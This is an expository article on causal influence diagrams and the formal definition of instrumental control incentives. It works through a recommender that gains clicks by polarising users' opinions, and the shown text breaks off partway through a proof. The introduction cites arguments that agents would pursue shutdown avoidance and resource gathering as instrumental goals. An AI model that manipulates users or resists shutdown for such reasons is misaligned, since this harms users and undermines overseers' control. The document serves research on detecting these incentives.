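# Causal influence diagrams and instrumental control incentives

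## How a causal influence diagram represents a decision problem

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what it observes before deciding, how the decision affects the world, and which outcomes count towards the agent's objective. AI safety researchers use these graphs to study incentives, especially which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence as a means to its goal.

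The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as gathering computing resources or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis in statistics, Carey (2024) notes that nobody had formally defined these "instrumental goals", which left it unclear how they relate to an agent's incentives or intentions. The instrumental control incentive is an attempt at a formal definition, and it presupposes a causal influence diagram of the decision problem.

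One could also compute the agent's best strategy and see what it does, but that requires exact knowledge of how every variable depends on every other, which the designer of a system rarely has. It is easier to know the rough structure, meaning which variables affect which. Someone who builds a news recommender may not know how far a political post shifts a reader's opinions, but still be confident that posts can shift opinions and that opinions affect clicks. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) defend the graphical approach on these grounds in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They add that the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several candidate structures if the designer is unsure which is right. However, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Agent Incentives*, the paper that introduced the instrumental control incentive in its present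 form, that a graph alone does not help compare the strength of two incentives.

### Graphs, functions and noise

A directed acyclic graph consists of nodes connected by arrows, and following the arrows never leads from a node back to itself. A standard example comes from Judea Pearl, whose theory of causal models underlies this work. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. The arrows are burglar → alarm, earthquake → alarm and alarm → call. Burglar and earthquake are the *parents* of alarm, and call is a *descendant* of all three other nodes. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as burglar → alarm → call. Because the arrows are causal, disabling the alarm may prevent the call but does not affect whether there is a burglar.

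The graph contains only the structure. A *model* also specifies exactly how each variable depends on its parents, and many models can share one graph. This matters because the main theorems are about which incentives can arise in at least one model with a given graph.

In Pearl's structural causal models (SCMs), each variable X has a function f_X. The inputs of f_X are the parents of X and one extra variable ε_X, the exogenous or background noise, which stands for everything about X that the modeller leaves out. The functions themselves involve no chance, so all the randomness sits in the noise. Formally, an SCM is a tuple ⟨ε, V, F, P⟩, where

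- ε is the set of noise variables;
- V is the set of variables that the modeller does describe (the endogenous variables), one for each node;
- F contains one function for each variable in V;
- P is a probability distribution over the noise.

Once the noise variables have values, the functions determine every variable in turn, parents before children. The probability that a variable W equals w is the total probability of all noise settings that make W equal w. The definition used here also requires the noise variables to be independent, so if two variables have a hidden common cause, the modeller must draw that cause as a node instead of including it in the noise.

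Carey illustrates the rest of the vocabulary with a garden sprinkler. Let S be 1 if the sprinkler is on, which happens half the time, and let H be 1 if the grass is healthy. On nine lawns in ten, H equals S, so the grass is healthy if and only if the sprinkler is on. On the tenth lawn, ε_H = 1 and the relation flips, so the grass is healthy only when the sprinkler is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9.

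An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function of X with the constant x and leaves all other functions unchanged. If a gardener lays healthy turf, which is do(H = 1), the probability that the sprinkler is on stays at 0.5, because S does not depend on H. If the gardener turns on the sprinkler, which is do(S = 1), the grass is healthy with probability 0.9. Seeing healthy grass and making the grass healthy should therefore lead to different beliefs about the sprinkler. This difference comes from the direction of the arrow and cannot be read from a table of how often S and H occur together.

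A *potential response* is the value a variable would take under an intervention, with the noise unchanged. For example, H_{S=1} is the state of the grass if the sprinkler were on. Because the noise stays the same, we can ask about this particular lawn as well as about lawns in general. Suppose the grass is healthy and we want to know whether it would be healthy with the sprinkler on. We first update the noise. Given healthy grass, the lawn is ordinary with probability 0.9 and contrary with probability 0.1. We then set S to 1 and recompute H, which gives a probability of 0.9 that the grass would be healthy.

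This last type of question, a *counterfactual*, depends on more than experiments can reveal. Consider a second model in which one lawn in ten is always healthy, one in ten never is, and the other eight follow the sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on again gives healthy grass with probability 0.9, and turning it off gives 0.1, exactly as in the first model. No experiment that sets the sprinkler and then looks at the grass could separate the two. Yet here a lawn that is in fact healthy would certainly be healthy with the sprinkler on, so the answer to the counterfactual question is 1 instead of 0.9. (Carey makes the same point with shares of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, which do not quite reproduce the first model's experimental results; the shares above do.)

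### Decisions, utilities and observations

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node. A *decision node*, drawn as a rectangle, is a variable whose value the agent chooses. A *utility node*, drawn as a diamond or an octagon, takes real values, and the agent maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes. Every other variable, whether or not the agent observes it, is a *structure node*, which some papers call a "chance node". In the 2021 definition, utility nodes have no children. The 2019 paper omitted this rule because the rule makes some sequential problems awkward to draw.

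Arrows have two meanings, depending on where they end. The 2019 paper has an example that brings this out. A machine-learning system recommends a calorie intake, and its objective is the user's fitness. Fitness depends on calorie intake and on physical activity. The system cannot measure activity, but it does receive a step count from a fitness tracker. So the arrows are

- physical activity → step count;
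- physical activity → fitness;
- calorie intake → fitness;
- step count → calorie intake.

The arrow from physical activity to step count represents a direct causal dependence, meaning that activity is an input to the function that produces the count. The arrow from step count to calorie intake is an *information link*. Calorie intake is the decision, and a decision node has no function until somebody picks a rule for it. The link means that the rule may use the step count, because the count is available when the system decides. The rule does not have to use it, and an agent may well do best by ignoring some of what it observes. There is no arrow from physical activity to calorie intake, so the rule can respond to activity only through the step count. An arrow from fitness to calorie intake is not possible because it would create a cycle, in which the agent would have to observe the result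 of its decision before making it.

A *decision context* is a combination of values for everything the agent observes. In the fitness example, each possible step count is one context.

The graph becomes a complete decision problem when the modeller adds functions and noise. Everitt and colleagues named the result a structural causal influence model, or SCIM, which they pronounce "skim". It is a tuple ⟨G, ε, F, P⟩, in which

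- G is a causal influence diagram whose variables each have finitely many possible values;
- ε contains one noise variable for every node, decisions included;
- F contains one function for every node except the decisions;
- P is a distribution under which the noise variables are independent.

Carey uses the same components but starts from the functions and a list of what the agent can observe at each decision, then derives the graph from them.

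What F lacks is a function for the decision, and the agent's task is to supply one. With a single decision D, a *policy* π is a function from the decision context and the noise ε_D to a value of D. The noise lets the agent randomise. Put π in the empty place and the SCIM M turns into an ordinary structural causal model:

M_π = ⟨ε, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩

Everything in the previous section now applies, so one can intervene on any node, including the decision, and work out the potential responses. The information links are now causal arrows like the rest. For example, under a policy that uses the step count, a user who shakes the tracker changes the recommendation.

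Each policy π produces a structural causal model, which determines its expected total utility, E_π[U]. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total utility. Several policies can tie for the maximum, so definitions of incentives have to account for ties. Carey points out that some ways of randomising are impossible because ε_D has only finitely many values. For a single decision, this doesn't lower the maximum expected utility, since some deterministic policy always attains it. The agent can learn about and adapt to variables that are not descendants of the decision, but it cannot change them, so they have the same distribution under every policy.

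### The content recommender

Everitt and colleagues use one example throughout their discussion of instrumental control incentives. An algorithm recommends a series of posts to a user, and its objective is clicks. The designers want it to earn those clicks by showing content that suits the user's interests, rather than polarising content that changes the user so that their clicks are easier to predict.

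*Posts to show* is the decision node and *clicks* is the utility node. The user's opinions need two nodes, because they can inform the choice of posts and the posts can then change them. A single node would need an arrow into the decision and another back out of it, which would create a cycle. Nothing in the graph affects the first node, *original user opinions*. The second, *influenced user opinions*, represents the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. The paper's discussion also mentions a *model of user opinions* that the decision cannot affect. It fits naturally between the original opinions and the decision, because the recommender uses it to choose posts. The arrows are as follows.

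- original user opinions → model of user opinions
- model of user opinions → posts to show (an information link)
- original user opinions → influenced user opinions
- posts to show → influenced user opinions
- posts to show → clicks
- influenced user opinions → clicks

A missing arrow also has a meaning: one variable doesn't directly affect another. There is no arrow from the original opinions to clicks because a user's original opinions affect clicks only through their current opinions. The diagram also has no arrow from the decision to the original opinions, since those were formed before the decision.

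Some of these arrows follow from the system's design. The engineers chose clicks as the objective and built the recommender to work from a model of the user, so no experiment is needed to confirm either. The arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks represent claims about people, which a modeller can get wrong.

Everitt and colleagues reduce the example to three variables. The decision D is to show political or apolitical posts, O is the user's opinion and U is the number of clicks. The functions are O = f_O(D, ε_O) and U = f_U(D, O, ε_U). The recommender observes nothing, so a policy is a rule D = π(ε_D). Suppose that the policy shows political posts, and let d stand for apolitical ones. Then O is the opinion that the user actually forms, and O_d is the opinion that the same user, with the same noise ε_O, would have formed after apolitical posts. The intervention do(D = d)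 sets D to d regardless of the policy and ε_D. The number of clicks that the political posts would have received from a user with the opinion O_d is a *nested counterfactual*, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive uses this quantity.

### What earlier diagrams can and cannot answer

Influence diagrams began as a tool for making hard decisions. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute used them in the 1970s in a study of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a technical report from 1981, presented the diagram as a formal description that a computer can process and that people without technical training can read. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that interested readers had to hunt for copies of the report until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it. Howard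 and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, credit the diagram with replacing decision trees, which were clumsy to handle. Incentive analysis uses the same notation to predict what a decision-maker will do rather than to help it decide.

In an ordinary influence diagram, an arrow into a chance node means probabilistic dependence, and a missing arrow means that two variables are independent once certain others are known. This is enough information to choose a policy, but a causal graph contains more, and Carey uses the sprinkler example to show the difference. S is now a decision, and the utility is 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 otherwise.

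- With an ordinary influence diagram one can work out what each policy achieves. Turning the sprinkler on has an expected utility of 0.9.
- With a causal influence diagram and a conditional probability distribution for each node that is not a decision, one can also work out the effect of interventions on those nodes. If a gardener lays healthy turf, the utility is 1 whatever the agent does with the sprinkler.
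- With a SCIM one can answer counterfactual questions as well: the sprinkler was on and the grass is healthy, so would it have been healthy with the sprinkler off?

The 2019 paper used conditional distributions instead of functions. The 2021 definitions require a full structural causal influence model (SCIM) because they use nested counterfactuals.

Heckerman and Shachter (2013) show in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a 1994 conference paper that went online much later, that an ordinary influence diagram can lack an arrow where there is a causal effect. Suppose you bet heads or tails on a fair coin, and the diagram has nodes for your bet and for whether you win, but none for the coin. You win with probability one half whichever way you bet, so the two nodes are independent and the diagram needs no arrow between them, even though your bet decides whether you win on any given toss.

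They also found that a diagram can need an arrow where there is no causal effect. In another of their examples, a person's genotype influences both lung cancer and cardiovascular health, smoking affects only lung cancer, and diet affects cardiovascular health. (They admit that these medical assumptions are questionable.) If the analyst leaves out the genotype, lung cancer and cardiovascular health are still correlated, so the diagram needs an arrow from the first to the second, even though the first does not affect the second.

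To fix the missing arrows, they defined a stricter kind of diagram and coined the name "causal influence diagram" for it. In such a diagram, once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, changing the decisions cannot make any further difference to that variable. The diagram of the bet without the coin fails this test until the analyst adds an arrow from bet to win. This 1994 definition is weaker than the one Everitt and colleagues adopted for the same term. It guarantees that every variable a decision affects is a descendant of that decision, but it does not determine which of those descendants affect which others, or any of the causal relations upstream of the decision.

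Everitt and colleagues explain in an appendix why this is not enough for studying incentives. In a simple version of their argument, an agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1. The variable X copies D, and the utility U copies X, so the true graph is D → X → U. Suppose an analyst instead draws D → X and D → U, with X and U both copying D. Whatever policy the agent follows, the two models agree on the probability of every combination of values. Both also pass the 1994 test, since in the redrawn graph D is the only parent of X and U and fully determines them. The models differ when X is held at 0 while the agent chooses D = 1, because U is then 0 in the true model and 1 in the redrawn one. All of the agent's utility comes through X in the true model, whereas in the redrawn one X is a by-product that the agent would have no use for controlling. If X is the user's opinion and U is clicks, the redrawn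 graph hides what the recommender's designers were worried about.

A similar problem can arise upstream of the decision. Suppose Y determines X, and the agent observes X before it decides. Reversing the arrow between Y and X and adjusting the probabilities again leaves the joint distribution the same under every policy. The reversed graph also passes the weaker test, because the decision affects neither variable. However, a change to Y reaches the agent's decision only in the original graph. The reversed graph therefore gives the wrong answer to an analyst who wants to know whether the decision responds to Y, which might be an applicant's race or a shutdown command.

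Heckerman and Shachter showed that, in a diagram without superfluous arrows, every arrow becomes causal if the analyst adds a decision for each uncertain variable that has children, with options to force the variable to any of its values or leave it alone. They wanted to define cause in terms of decisions, and they distrusted Pearl's approach, which starts from interventions. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, their longer treatment from the following year, they argue that one must already know what causes what to tell whether an action intervenes on one variable alone. Suppose we want to see how feeling wealthy affects a person's happiness, and we make them feel wealthy by giving them a large sum that they know is stolen. This is a clean intervention on wealth if the person does not care where money comes from, but for most people the theft also affects happiness directly.

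Heckerman and Shachter's construction adds an unnecessary step for incentive analysis. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that a fully causal graph lets the analyst ask about any node without first inventing a decision that controls it. The worry about stolen money still has some force, though, and it applies to the recommender. A post that persuades a user and a post that merely exhausts them may leave the same stated opinions but have different effects on clicks. If so, "influenced user opinions" is too coarse a variable, and setting it to a value has no definite result. Heckerman and Shachter recommend applying the clarity test from decision analysis, which a variable passes if a clairvoyant who can see everything could name its value. The user's opinions fail this test until the modeller specifies which opinions, at what time and on what measure.

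One of the SCIM's two close predecessors is Howard canonical form, named after the Howard of the original report. Every variable downstream of a decision is a deterministic function, and the uncertainty moves into a separate "mechanism" node that the decision cannot affect. For smoking and lung cancer, the mechanism has four possible states: cancer only if the person smokes, cancer only if the person doesn't, cancer in either case, and cancer in neither. The number of states grows fast, because a variable with r values whose relevant parents have q combinations of values needs a mechanism with r^q states, and someone has to assign them probabilities. Howard canonical form supports counterfactuals only downstream of decisions, whereas a SCIM has a function for every node that is not a decision.

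The other precursor is the "functional influence diagram", which the statistician Philip Dawid described in 2002 and which uses structural functions in place of conditional probabilities. Everitt and colleagues credit him with the original proposal, but he did not advocate it. According to the 2019 paper, he objected that deterministic functions force the modeller to specify relationships about which they may know nothing, and that these arbitrary choices can change the answer to a counterfactual question. Dawid (2014) still held that an approach to causality without potential responses or deterministic functions is philosophically and mathematically more straightforward. The two sprinkler models support his objection, because they agree on every experiment but disagree on the counterfactual. Data from such experiments would not help anyone choose between them. The objection matters when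 someone concludes that a particular SCIM contains an incentive, since that conclusion can rest on functions nobody could check. It does not apply to a proof that a graph rules out an incentive, which holds for every choice of functions that fits the graph.

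## The definition of an instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, its decision affects its utility by way of X. The decision must be able to change X, and that change must affect utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a preprint that later became part of *Agent Incentives*, builds the definition from these two requirements and calls the concept a "control incentive". Its example is a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results directly and also through attendance.

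The first requirement is that X affects utility. U_x is the utility that would result if something set X to x. If U_x never differs from U, the agent has nothing to gain from a change in X. Student illness meets this requirement because it reduces attendance, so the lecturer would benefit from being able to cure her students. But illness fails the second requirement, that the decision affects X, because its potential response X_d equals X whether or not the lecture goes online. Attendance meets both requirements, since it affects utility and depends on the lecturer's decision.

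Checking the requirements separately is not enough, though. Suppose that going online would cut attendance from 80 students to 60, but results suffer only when fewer than 30 turn up. The decision changes attendance, and attendance can matter, yet no change within the lecturer's reach has any effect on the results. So we have to take the value X would have under d and put exactly that value into the utility. This is the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}. For any setting ε of the noise,

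U_{X_d}(ε) = U_x(ε), where x = X_d(ε).

One can compute it by running the model twice with the same noise:

1. Set the decision to d and note the value x that X takes.
2. Go back to the decision the policy actually makes, hold X at x, and compute the utility.

In the second run, variables downstream of X respond to x, and everything else responds to the actual decision. If the lecture is in fact offline and d is the decision to put it online, U_{X_d} is the test result students would get without an online lecture, but with class attendance at the level it would have had if the lecture were online.

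The full definition is as follows. There is an ICI on X in a decision context pa if, for every optimal policy π*, some decision d satisfies

E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_{π*}[U | pa].

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects after observing pa and acting optimally. The left-hand side is the utility the agent would expect if X alone took the value it would have had under decision d.

### The recommender in numbers

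Let D = 1 stand for provocative posts and D = 0 for apolitical ones, and let O = 1 if the user ends up with a polarised opinion. Provocative posts polarise 60% of users and apolitical posts 10%. The utility U is 1 if the user clicks on a given post and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is

0.3 − 0.1D + 0.5O.

A polarised user is therefore much more likely to click on anything, while provocative posts are slightly less clickable than apolitical ones for a user whose opinion is held fixed. The recommender observes nothing, so there is only one decision context. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

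Provocative posts yield 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 expected clicks per post, and apolitical posts yield 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, so the only optimal policy is to show provocative posts. If users saw provocative posts but held the opinions they would have formed under apolitical ones, expected clicks would fall to 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. Since 0.25 differs from 0.50, there is an ICI on opinion. In this example, provocative posts would get fewer clicks than apolitical posts without their effect on opinions.

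### Why "every optimal policy" and why "differs"

Suppose the recommender can also show quizzes, which users click half the time whatever their opinions. Quizzes and provocative posts then both earn 0.50, so showing only quizzes is an optimal policy. Changing users' opinions makes no difference to clicks under that policy, so there is no ICI. If quizzes earned 0.49 instead, showing provocative posts would again be the only optimal policy, and there would be an ICI. Because the definition requires "every optimal policy" to benefit through X, an ICI exists only when the agent cannot do its best without an effect through X. But when policies tie, the absence of an ICI is weak reassurance, because training could produce the provocative recommender as easily as the one that shows quizzes.

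A tie between decisions need not remove the incentive. Suppose there are again two kinds of post, but provocative ones are less clickable than before, so that expected clicks are 0.3 − 0.25D + 0.5O. Both choices now yield 0.35, and every policy is optimal. Substituting the opinions from apolitical posts under provocative posts lowers expected clicks from 0.35 to 0.10, while the reverse substitution under apolitical posts raises them from 0.35 to 0.60. The ICI remains because changing opinions changes expected clicks under either choice. It would disappear if the definition required utility to fall, since no substitution lowers utility under the apolitical policy.

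Even with a single optimal policy, the agent's effect on X can lower its utility. Let expected clicks be 0.3 + 0.5D − 0.2O, so that provocative posts attract more clicks but polarised users click less. Provocative posts are optimal, with 0.68 expected clicks against 0.28 for apolitical posts. If the recommender showed provocative posts but users held the opinions that apolitical posts produce, expected clicks would rise to 0.78. There is an ICI on opinion here too, although polarising users reduces the recommender's expected clicks. An ICI therefore does not imply that the agent benefits from the influence it actually has on X, and the claim that the agent is aiming at that influence needs a separate argument.

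The definition also compares expectations, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose polarisation makes half of users click more and the other half click less by the same amount, and the recommender cannot tell the two halves apart. Average clicks are then the same with or without polarisation, so there is no ICI, even though opinion affects each user's clicks. If the recommender observes which half a user belongs to, each half is a separate context with its own ICI.

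### The versions of 2020, 2021 and 2024

The 2020, 2021 and 2024 versions use the same inequality but differ in how they treat the decision d and the context. Carey and colleagues require that, for every optimal policy, the two expectations differ for some decision d and some context with positive probability. Everitt and colleagues fix a context first and define an ICI "in" that context. They require the inequality to hold for all optimal policies but don't specify d.

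This gap has to be filled by choosing d after the policy, as in the 2020 text and the definition above. If the inequality had to hold for every d, there would never be an ICI. A single-decision problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, and if d is the decision that this policy makes, then X_d equals X and the expectations agree. Fixing a single d in advance for all optimal policies does not work either. In the tied recommender, the inequality holds for d = 0 under provocative posts but not under apolitical ones, and the reverse is true for d = 1.

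The two treatments of context, by contrast, agree about whether a model contains an ICI at all, provided that only contexts with positive probability count. This is because an agent with a single decision can choose separately in each context. Suppose that in every context some optimal policy gets nothing through X. Following the corresponding policy in each context is then itself an optimal policy that gets nothing through X in any context, so there is no ICI under the 2020 definition either. The 2021 version also specifies in which contexts the incentive arises. For example, a recommender might have an ICI on the opinions of users who follow politics but not on the opinions of users who are indifferent to political posts.

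Carey's thesis keeps the 2021 form, including the unspecified d, but replaces the single variable X with a set of variables W. In the nested counterfactual, all the variables in W simultaneously take the values they would have under d. This matters when either of two variables is enough to produce the same outcome. Suppose provocative posts polarise both a user and the user's friends, and the user clicks if either is polarised. If only the user's opinion is set to what it would be without the provocative posts, the user still clicks because the friends are polarised. The same happens if only the friends' opinions are changed. The pair therefore has an ICI although neither variable has one alone, and a designer who checked the variables one at a time would miss it.

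A set of variables can also lack an ICI even when each variable in it has one. If X₁ and X₂ both copy D and utility is X₁ − X₂, then utility is 0 whatever the agent does. Changing X₁ alone changes utility, so X₁ has an ICI, and so does X₂ for the same reason. Changing both together leaves utility at 0, so the pair has no ICI. The individual variables are therefore worth checking as well as the set.

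### Natural indirect effects

The quantity in the definition comes from mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect runs through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a conference paper from 2001, considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the *natural indirect effect* of the drug on an untreated patient, we withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated, so that any change in recovery is due to the aspirin.

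For an ICI, the policy's actual decision replaces "untreated", d replaces "treated", and X replaces aspirin. The natural indirect effect is then E[U_{X_d}] − E[U], computed within the decision context. Carey and colleagues note that an ICI exists exactly when, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision in some context has a nonzero average natural indirect effect on utility through X.

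Pearl also explains that one can isolate a direct effect by holding the intermediate variable constant, but that this method does not work for an indirect effect. In the recommender's graph, holding opinions fixed blocks the route through opinion. No variable sits on the direct arrow from posts to clicks, so nothing can be held fixed to block that arrow while leaving the other route open. The calculation therefore has to use one value of the decision to work out opinions and another to work out clicks.

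If the noise variables are independent and nothing confounds the effect of the decision on opinion, Pearl's formula gives the answer from ordinary conditional probabilities. For the recommender, with D = 1 as the actual decision and d = 0, it is

Σ_o E[U | D=1, O=o] × (P(O=o | D=0) − P(O=o | D=1))
= 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4) + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.25,

which is the drop from 0.50 to 0.25.

The literature contains more than one definition of an indirect effect because the actual decision and the alternative can swap roles. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), James Robins and Sander Greenland originally used the names "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", and Pearl renamed these "natural" effects. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the different definitions generally give different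 results when the cause and the intermediate variable interact.

The decision we start from can determine whether there is an ICI, as well as the size of the effect. Suppose expected clicks are 0.3 + 0.4 × D × O, so that opinion only matters for provocative posts. If we start from apolitical posts and substitute the opinions that provocative posts would produce, expected clicks stay at 0.30. If we start from provocative posts, which are optimal and give 0.54, and substitute the opinions that apolitical posts would produce, expected clicks fall to 0.34. The definition starts from what the optimal policy does, so there is an ICI.

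### Two copies of the decision

In a later blog post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same condition more intuitively. They imagine an environment in which the agent has two copies of its decision, one that influences the world only through X and one that influences it in every other way. X has an ICI if the copy that acts through X affects utility.

For the original recommender, one copy determines the opinions that users form and the other determines the posts they are asked to click on. The expected clicks are:

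| | Opinions formed under apolitical posts | Opinions formed under provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on apolitical posts | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Clicks on provocative posts | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The real recommender has one decision, so it can only reach 0.35 or 0.50. With two copies of that decision, it would do best to polarise its users with one and then show them apolitical posts with the other, which yields 0.60. Controlling opinion is therefore useful for its effect on clicks, apart from anything else the posts do.

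To match the formal definition, the copy that acts outside X has to follow a policy that is optimal in the original problem, and the agent cannot re-optimise once it has two copies. This matters in the quiz example, where the copy that acts through opinion would affect clicks if the other copy showed provocative posts, but not if the other copy showed quizzes, which is optimal.

### Can an experiment measure it?

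Nobody can observe U_{X_d} for an individual when d differs from the actual decision. To learn which opinion a particular user would form under apolitical posts, the recommender has to show that user apolitical posts. It then can't show the same user provocative posts without changing that opinion. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world" counterfactuals, because they combine what happens under two incompatible settings of one variable. They stress that no experimental intervention on the cause and the intermediate variable corresponds to these counterfactuals.

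Averages over many users do not automatically solve the problem. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) contains a theorem that rewrites any nested counterfactual without the nesting, which makes the difficulty easier to see. The expected clicks of 0.25 are the sum of two shares of users:

- those whom apolitical posts would polarise and who would click on a provocative post if polarised;
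- those whom apolitical posts would not polarise and who would click on a provocative post if not polarised.

One experiment can measure what share of users become polarised when shown apolitical posts. A second, if it could set opinions directly, would measure how often polarised users click on provocative posts. Neither shows how much overlap there is between the users whom apolitical posts polarise and those who would click on provocative posts if polarised. Pearl's formula multiplies the two rates, which assumes that the opinion a user would form under apolitical posts is independent of how that user would respond to provocative ones.

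Robins and colleagues describe a case where that assumption fails. They imagine a study of ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness. The trial assigns the drug at random, and participants can visit a clinic that treats a harmful reaction to it. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and they have no clinic. People who are keener on medical care are more likely to take the drug outside the trial and more likely to accept treatment at the clinic inside it. The comparison between people with and without the drug is fair within each setting, because assignment is random inside the trial and keenness affects eyesight only through the drug outside it. Yet the drug choice a person would make outside the trial is related to how well that person's eyes would fare inside it, because both depend on keenness.

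Because the noise terms in a SCIM are independent, a SCIM of this study would need a node for keenness, and the counterfactual would then be well defined. But a modeller who left keenness out could not detect the omission from data on trial membership, drug use and eyesight, even with experiments that set the first two.

One reply is to drop the independence assumption and calculate the range of answers that the experiments allow. In the recommender, apolitical posts polarise 10% of users, 70% of users would click on a provocative post if polarised, and 20% would click on one if not polarised. The first group on the list above can make up 0 to 10% of users, and the second 10% to 20%. The nested counterfactual therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.30. Even the upper end is well below the actual value of 0.50, so there is an ICI on opinion whatever the overlap between the groups. If users had clicked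 on provocative posts half the time regardless of opinion, the range would have been 0.40 to 0.60. That range includes the actual value of 0.50, so experiments could not have shown whether there was an ICI. Nabi and Benkeser caution that such bounds may be wide, although justified assumptions about the direction of an effect can narrow them.

Another option is to replace the two copies of the cause with real components. Robins and colleagues propose treating the cause as a set of separable components, one acting only through the intermediate variable and another acting only outside it. A future trial could then give people one component without the other. Nabi and Benkeser think this is plausible for some vaccines, whose constituents for immunity and for side reactions may be separable, but more contentious elsewhere. A company could try something similar with a recommender by showing users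 apolitical posts for a month, then switching to provocative posts for a day and counting that day's clicks. This would estimate the 0.25, provided that the earlier posts affect the later clicks only through opinion and that a day is too short for opinions to change.

Nabi and Benkeser also describe "interventional" effects, which replace each person's own X_d with a random draw from the distribution of X under d. Experiments can measure these effects, but the effects concern what happens when the distribution of opinions changes, and they need not reflect how the posts influence any particular user.

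The functions are sometimes known. Someone who trains an agent in a simulator has the code and the random seed. They can run the simulation with the decision set to d, record X, and then run it again from the same seed with the agent's own decision and X fixed at its recorded value. This produces U_{X_d} exactly, with no assumption about overlapping groups. Real users can't be rerun from a seed, so for a deployed recommender the functions remain a modelling assumption.

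In some models, whether there is an ICI depends on that assumption. Suppose a variable Z may depend on D, X copies Z, and utility is 1 if X equals Z and 0 otherwise. In one model, Z is a fair coin toss that D does not affect. In the other, choosing D = 1 turns the coin over. In both models, Z is 1 half the time under either decision, and no experiment on these variables can tell the models apart. Utility is always 1, so all policies are optimal. In the first model, X_d equals X and there is no ICI. In the second, X under the other decision would always be the opposite of the actual Z, so utility would drop to 0 and there is an ICI. Pearl's formula does not apply because the calculation requires Z to have one value when it determines X and another when it determines utility. Statisticians call such a variable a "recanting witness". Random draws of X do not help either, since they give the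 same result in both models.

None of this matters if the graph has no directed path from D through X to a utility node, and the same is true of Dawid's objection to deterministic functions.

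## The graphical criterion and its proof

Without a path from the decision through X to a utility node, there can be no ICI on X. The converse also holds, in a weaker sense. For diagrams with a single decision D, Everitt and colleagues prove the following theorem:

*A graph admits an ICI on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node.*

A graph *admits* an ICI on X if at least one SCIM with that graph has an ICI on X in some decision context. Carey and colleagues had already proved the same result for their "control incentive", using "is compatible with" instead of "admits".

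The theorem establishes that the criterion is both *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that if there is no path, no model with that graph has the incentive, and completeness means that if there is a path, at least one model does. A test that flagged every descendant of the decision would be sound but not complete, since it would also flag by-products that have no effect on utility. Because the criterion is complete, no test based on the graph alone could rule out more variables without sometimes being wrong.

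Paths may have length zero, so every node reaches itself, and X can be the decision or a utility node. If X is D, then U_{X_d} is U_d, and an ICI on the decision means that some other decision would change expected utility. If X is the only utility node, the definition reduces to the same comparison. A designer learns little from either case beyond the fact that the agent's choice matters.

However, a model can have an ICI on an intermediate variable without one on the decision. In the tied recommender of the previous section, switching between the two kinds of post does not change expected clicks, so there is no ICI on the decision, but there is one on opinion.

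### Soundness

Suppose the graph has no directed path from D through X to a utility node. Then it has no directed path from D to X or none from X to a utility node, because two such paths could be joined at X. The joined path could not visit a node twice, since the graph has no cycles. Take any SCIM with this graph, any policy π and any setting ε of the noise.

**D does not reach X.** D is not an ancestor of X, so the intervention do(D = d) leaves the functions of all X's ancestors unchanged. The noise is also unchanged. By induction from parents to children, each ancestor takes the same value as before, and so does X, which gives X_d(ε) = X(ε). The nested counterfactual therefore sets X to the value it already has, and utility stays the same.

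**X is not an ancestor of any utility node.** The decision may now change X, but the same step-by-step argument, applied to an intervention on X, gives U_x(ε) = U(ε) for every value x. One of those values is X_d(ε), so utility again stays the same.

In both cases, U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε) for every noise setting ε. The two expectations are therefore equal in every decision context and for every alternative decision d, so there is no ICI on X.

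The proof does not assume that π is optimal, so if there is no path, even a badly trained agent's decisions have no effect on its utility by way of X. The proof also does not depend on the distribution of the noise. If a modeller leaves out a common cause of two variables, so that their noise terms are correlated, the two utilities still agree for each noise setting and the conclusion stands. The proof does require that where the diagram has no arrow between two variables, neither directly affects the other in the real system.

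The argument also covers sets of variables, including pairs that have an ICI when neither variable has one alone, like the opinions of the user and the user's friends in the previous section. If no variable in a set lies on a path from D to a utility node, then those that D can affect cannot affect utility, and the others keep their values whatever D is. Changing them all together therefore has no effect on utility. So a set can have an ICI only if the graph admits one on at least one of its members, and a designer who uses the graph to check variables one at a time will not miss such a pair.

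### Completeness

For the other direction, we only need to find one model with the incentive. Suppose the graph contains the path

D = Z₀ → Z₁ → … → Zₙ = U,

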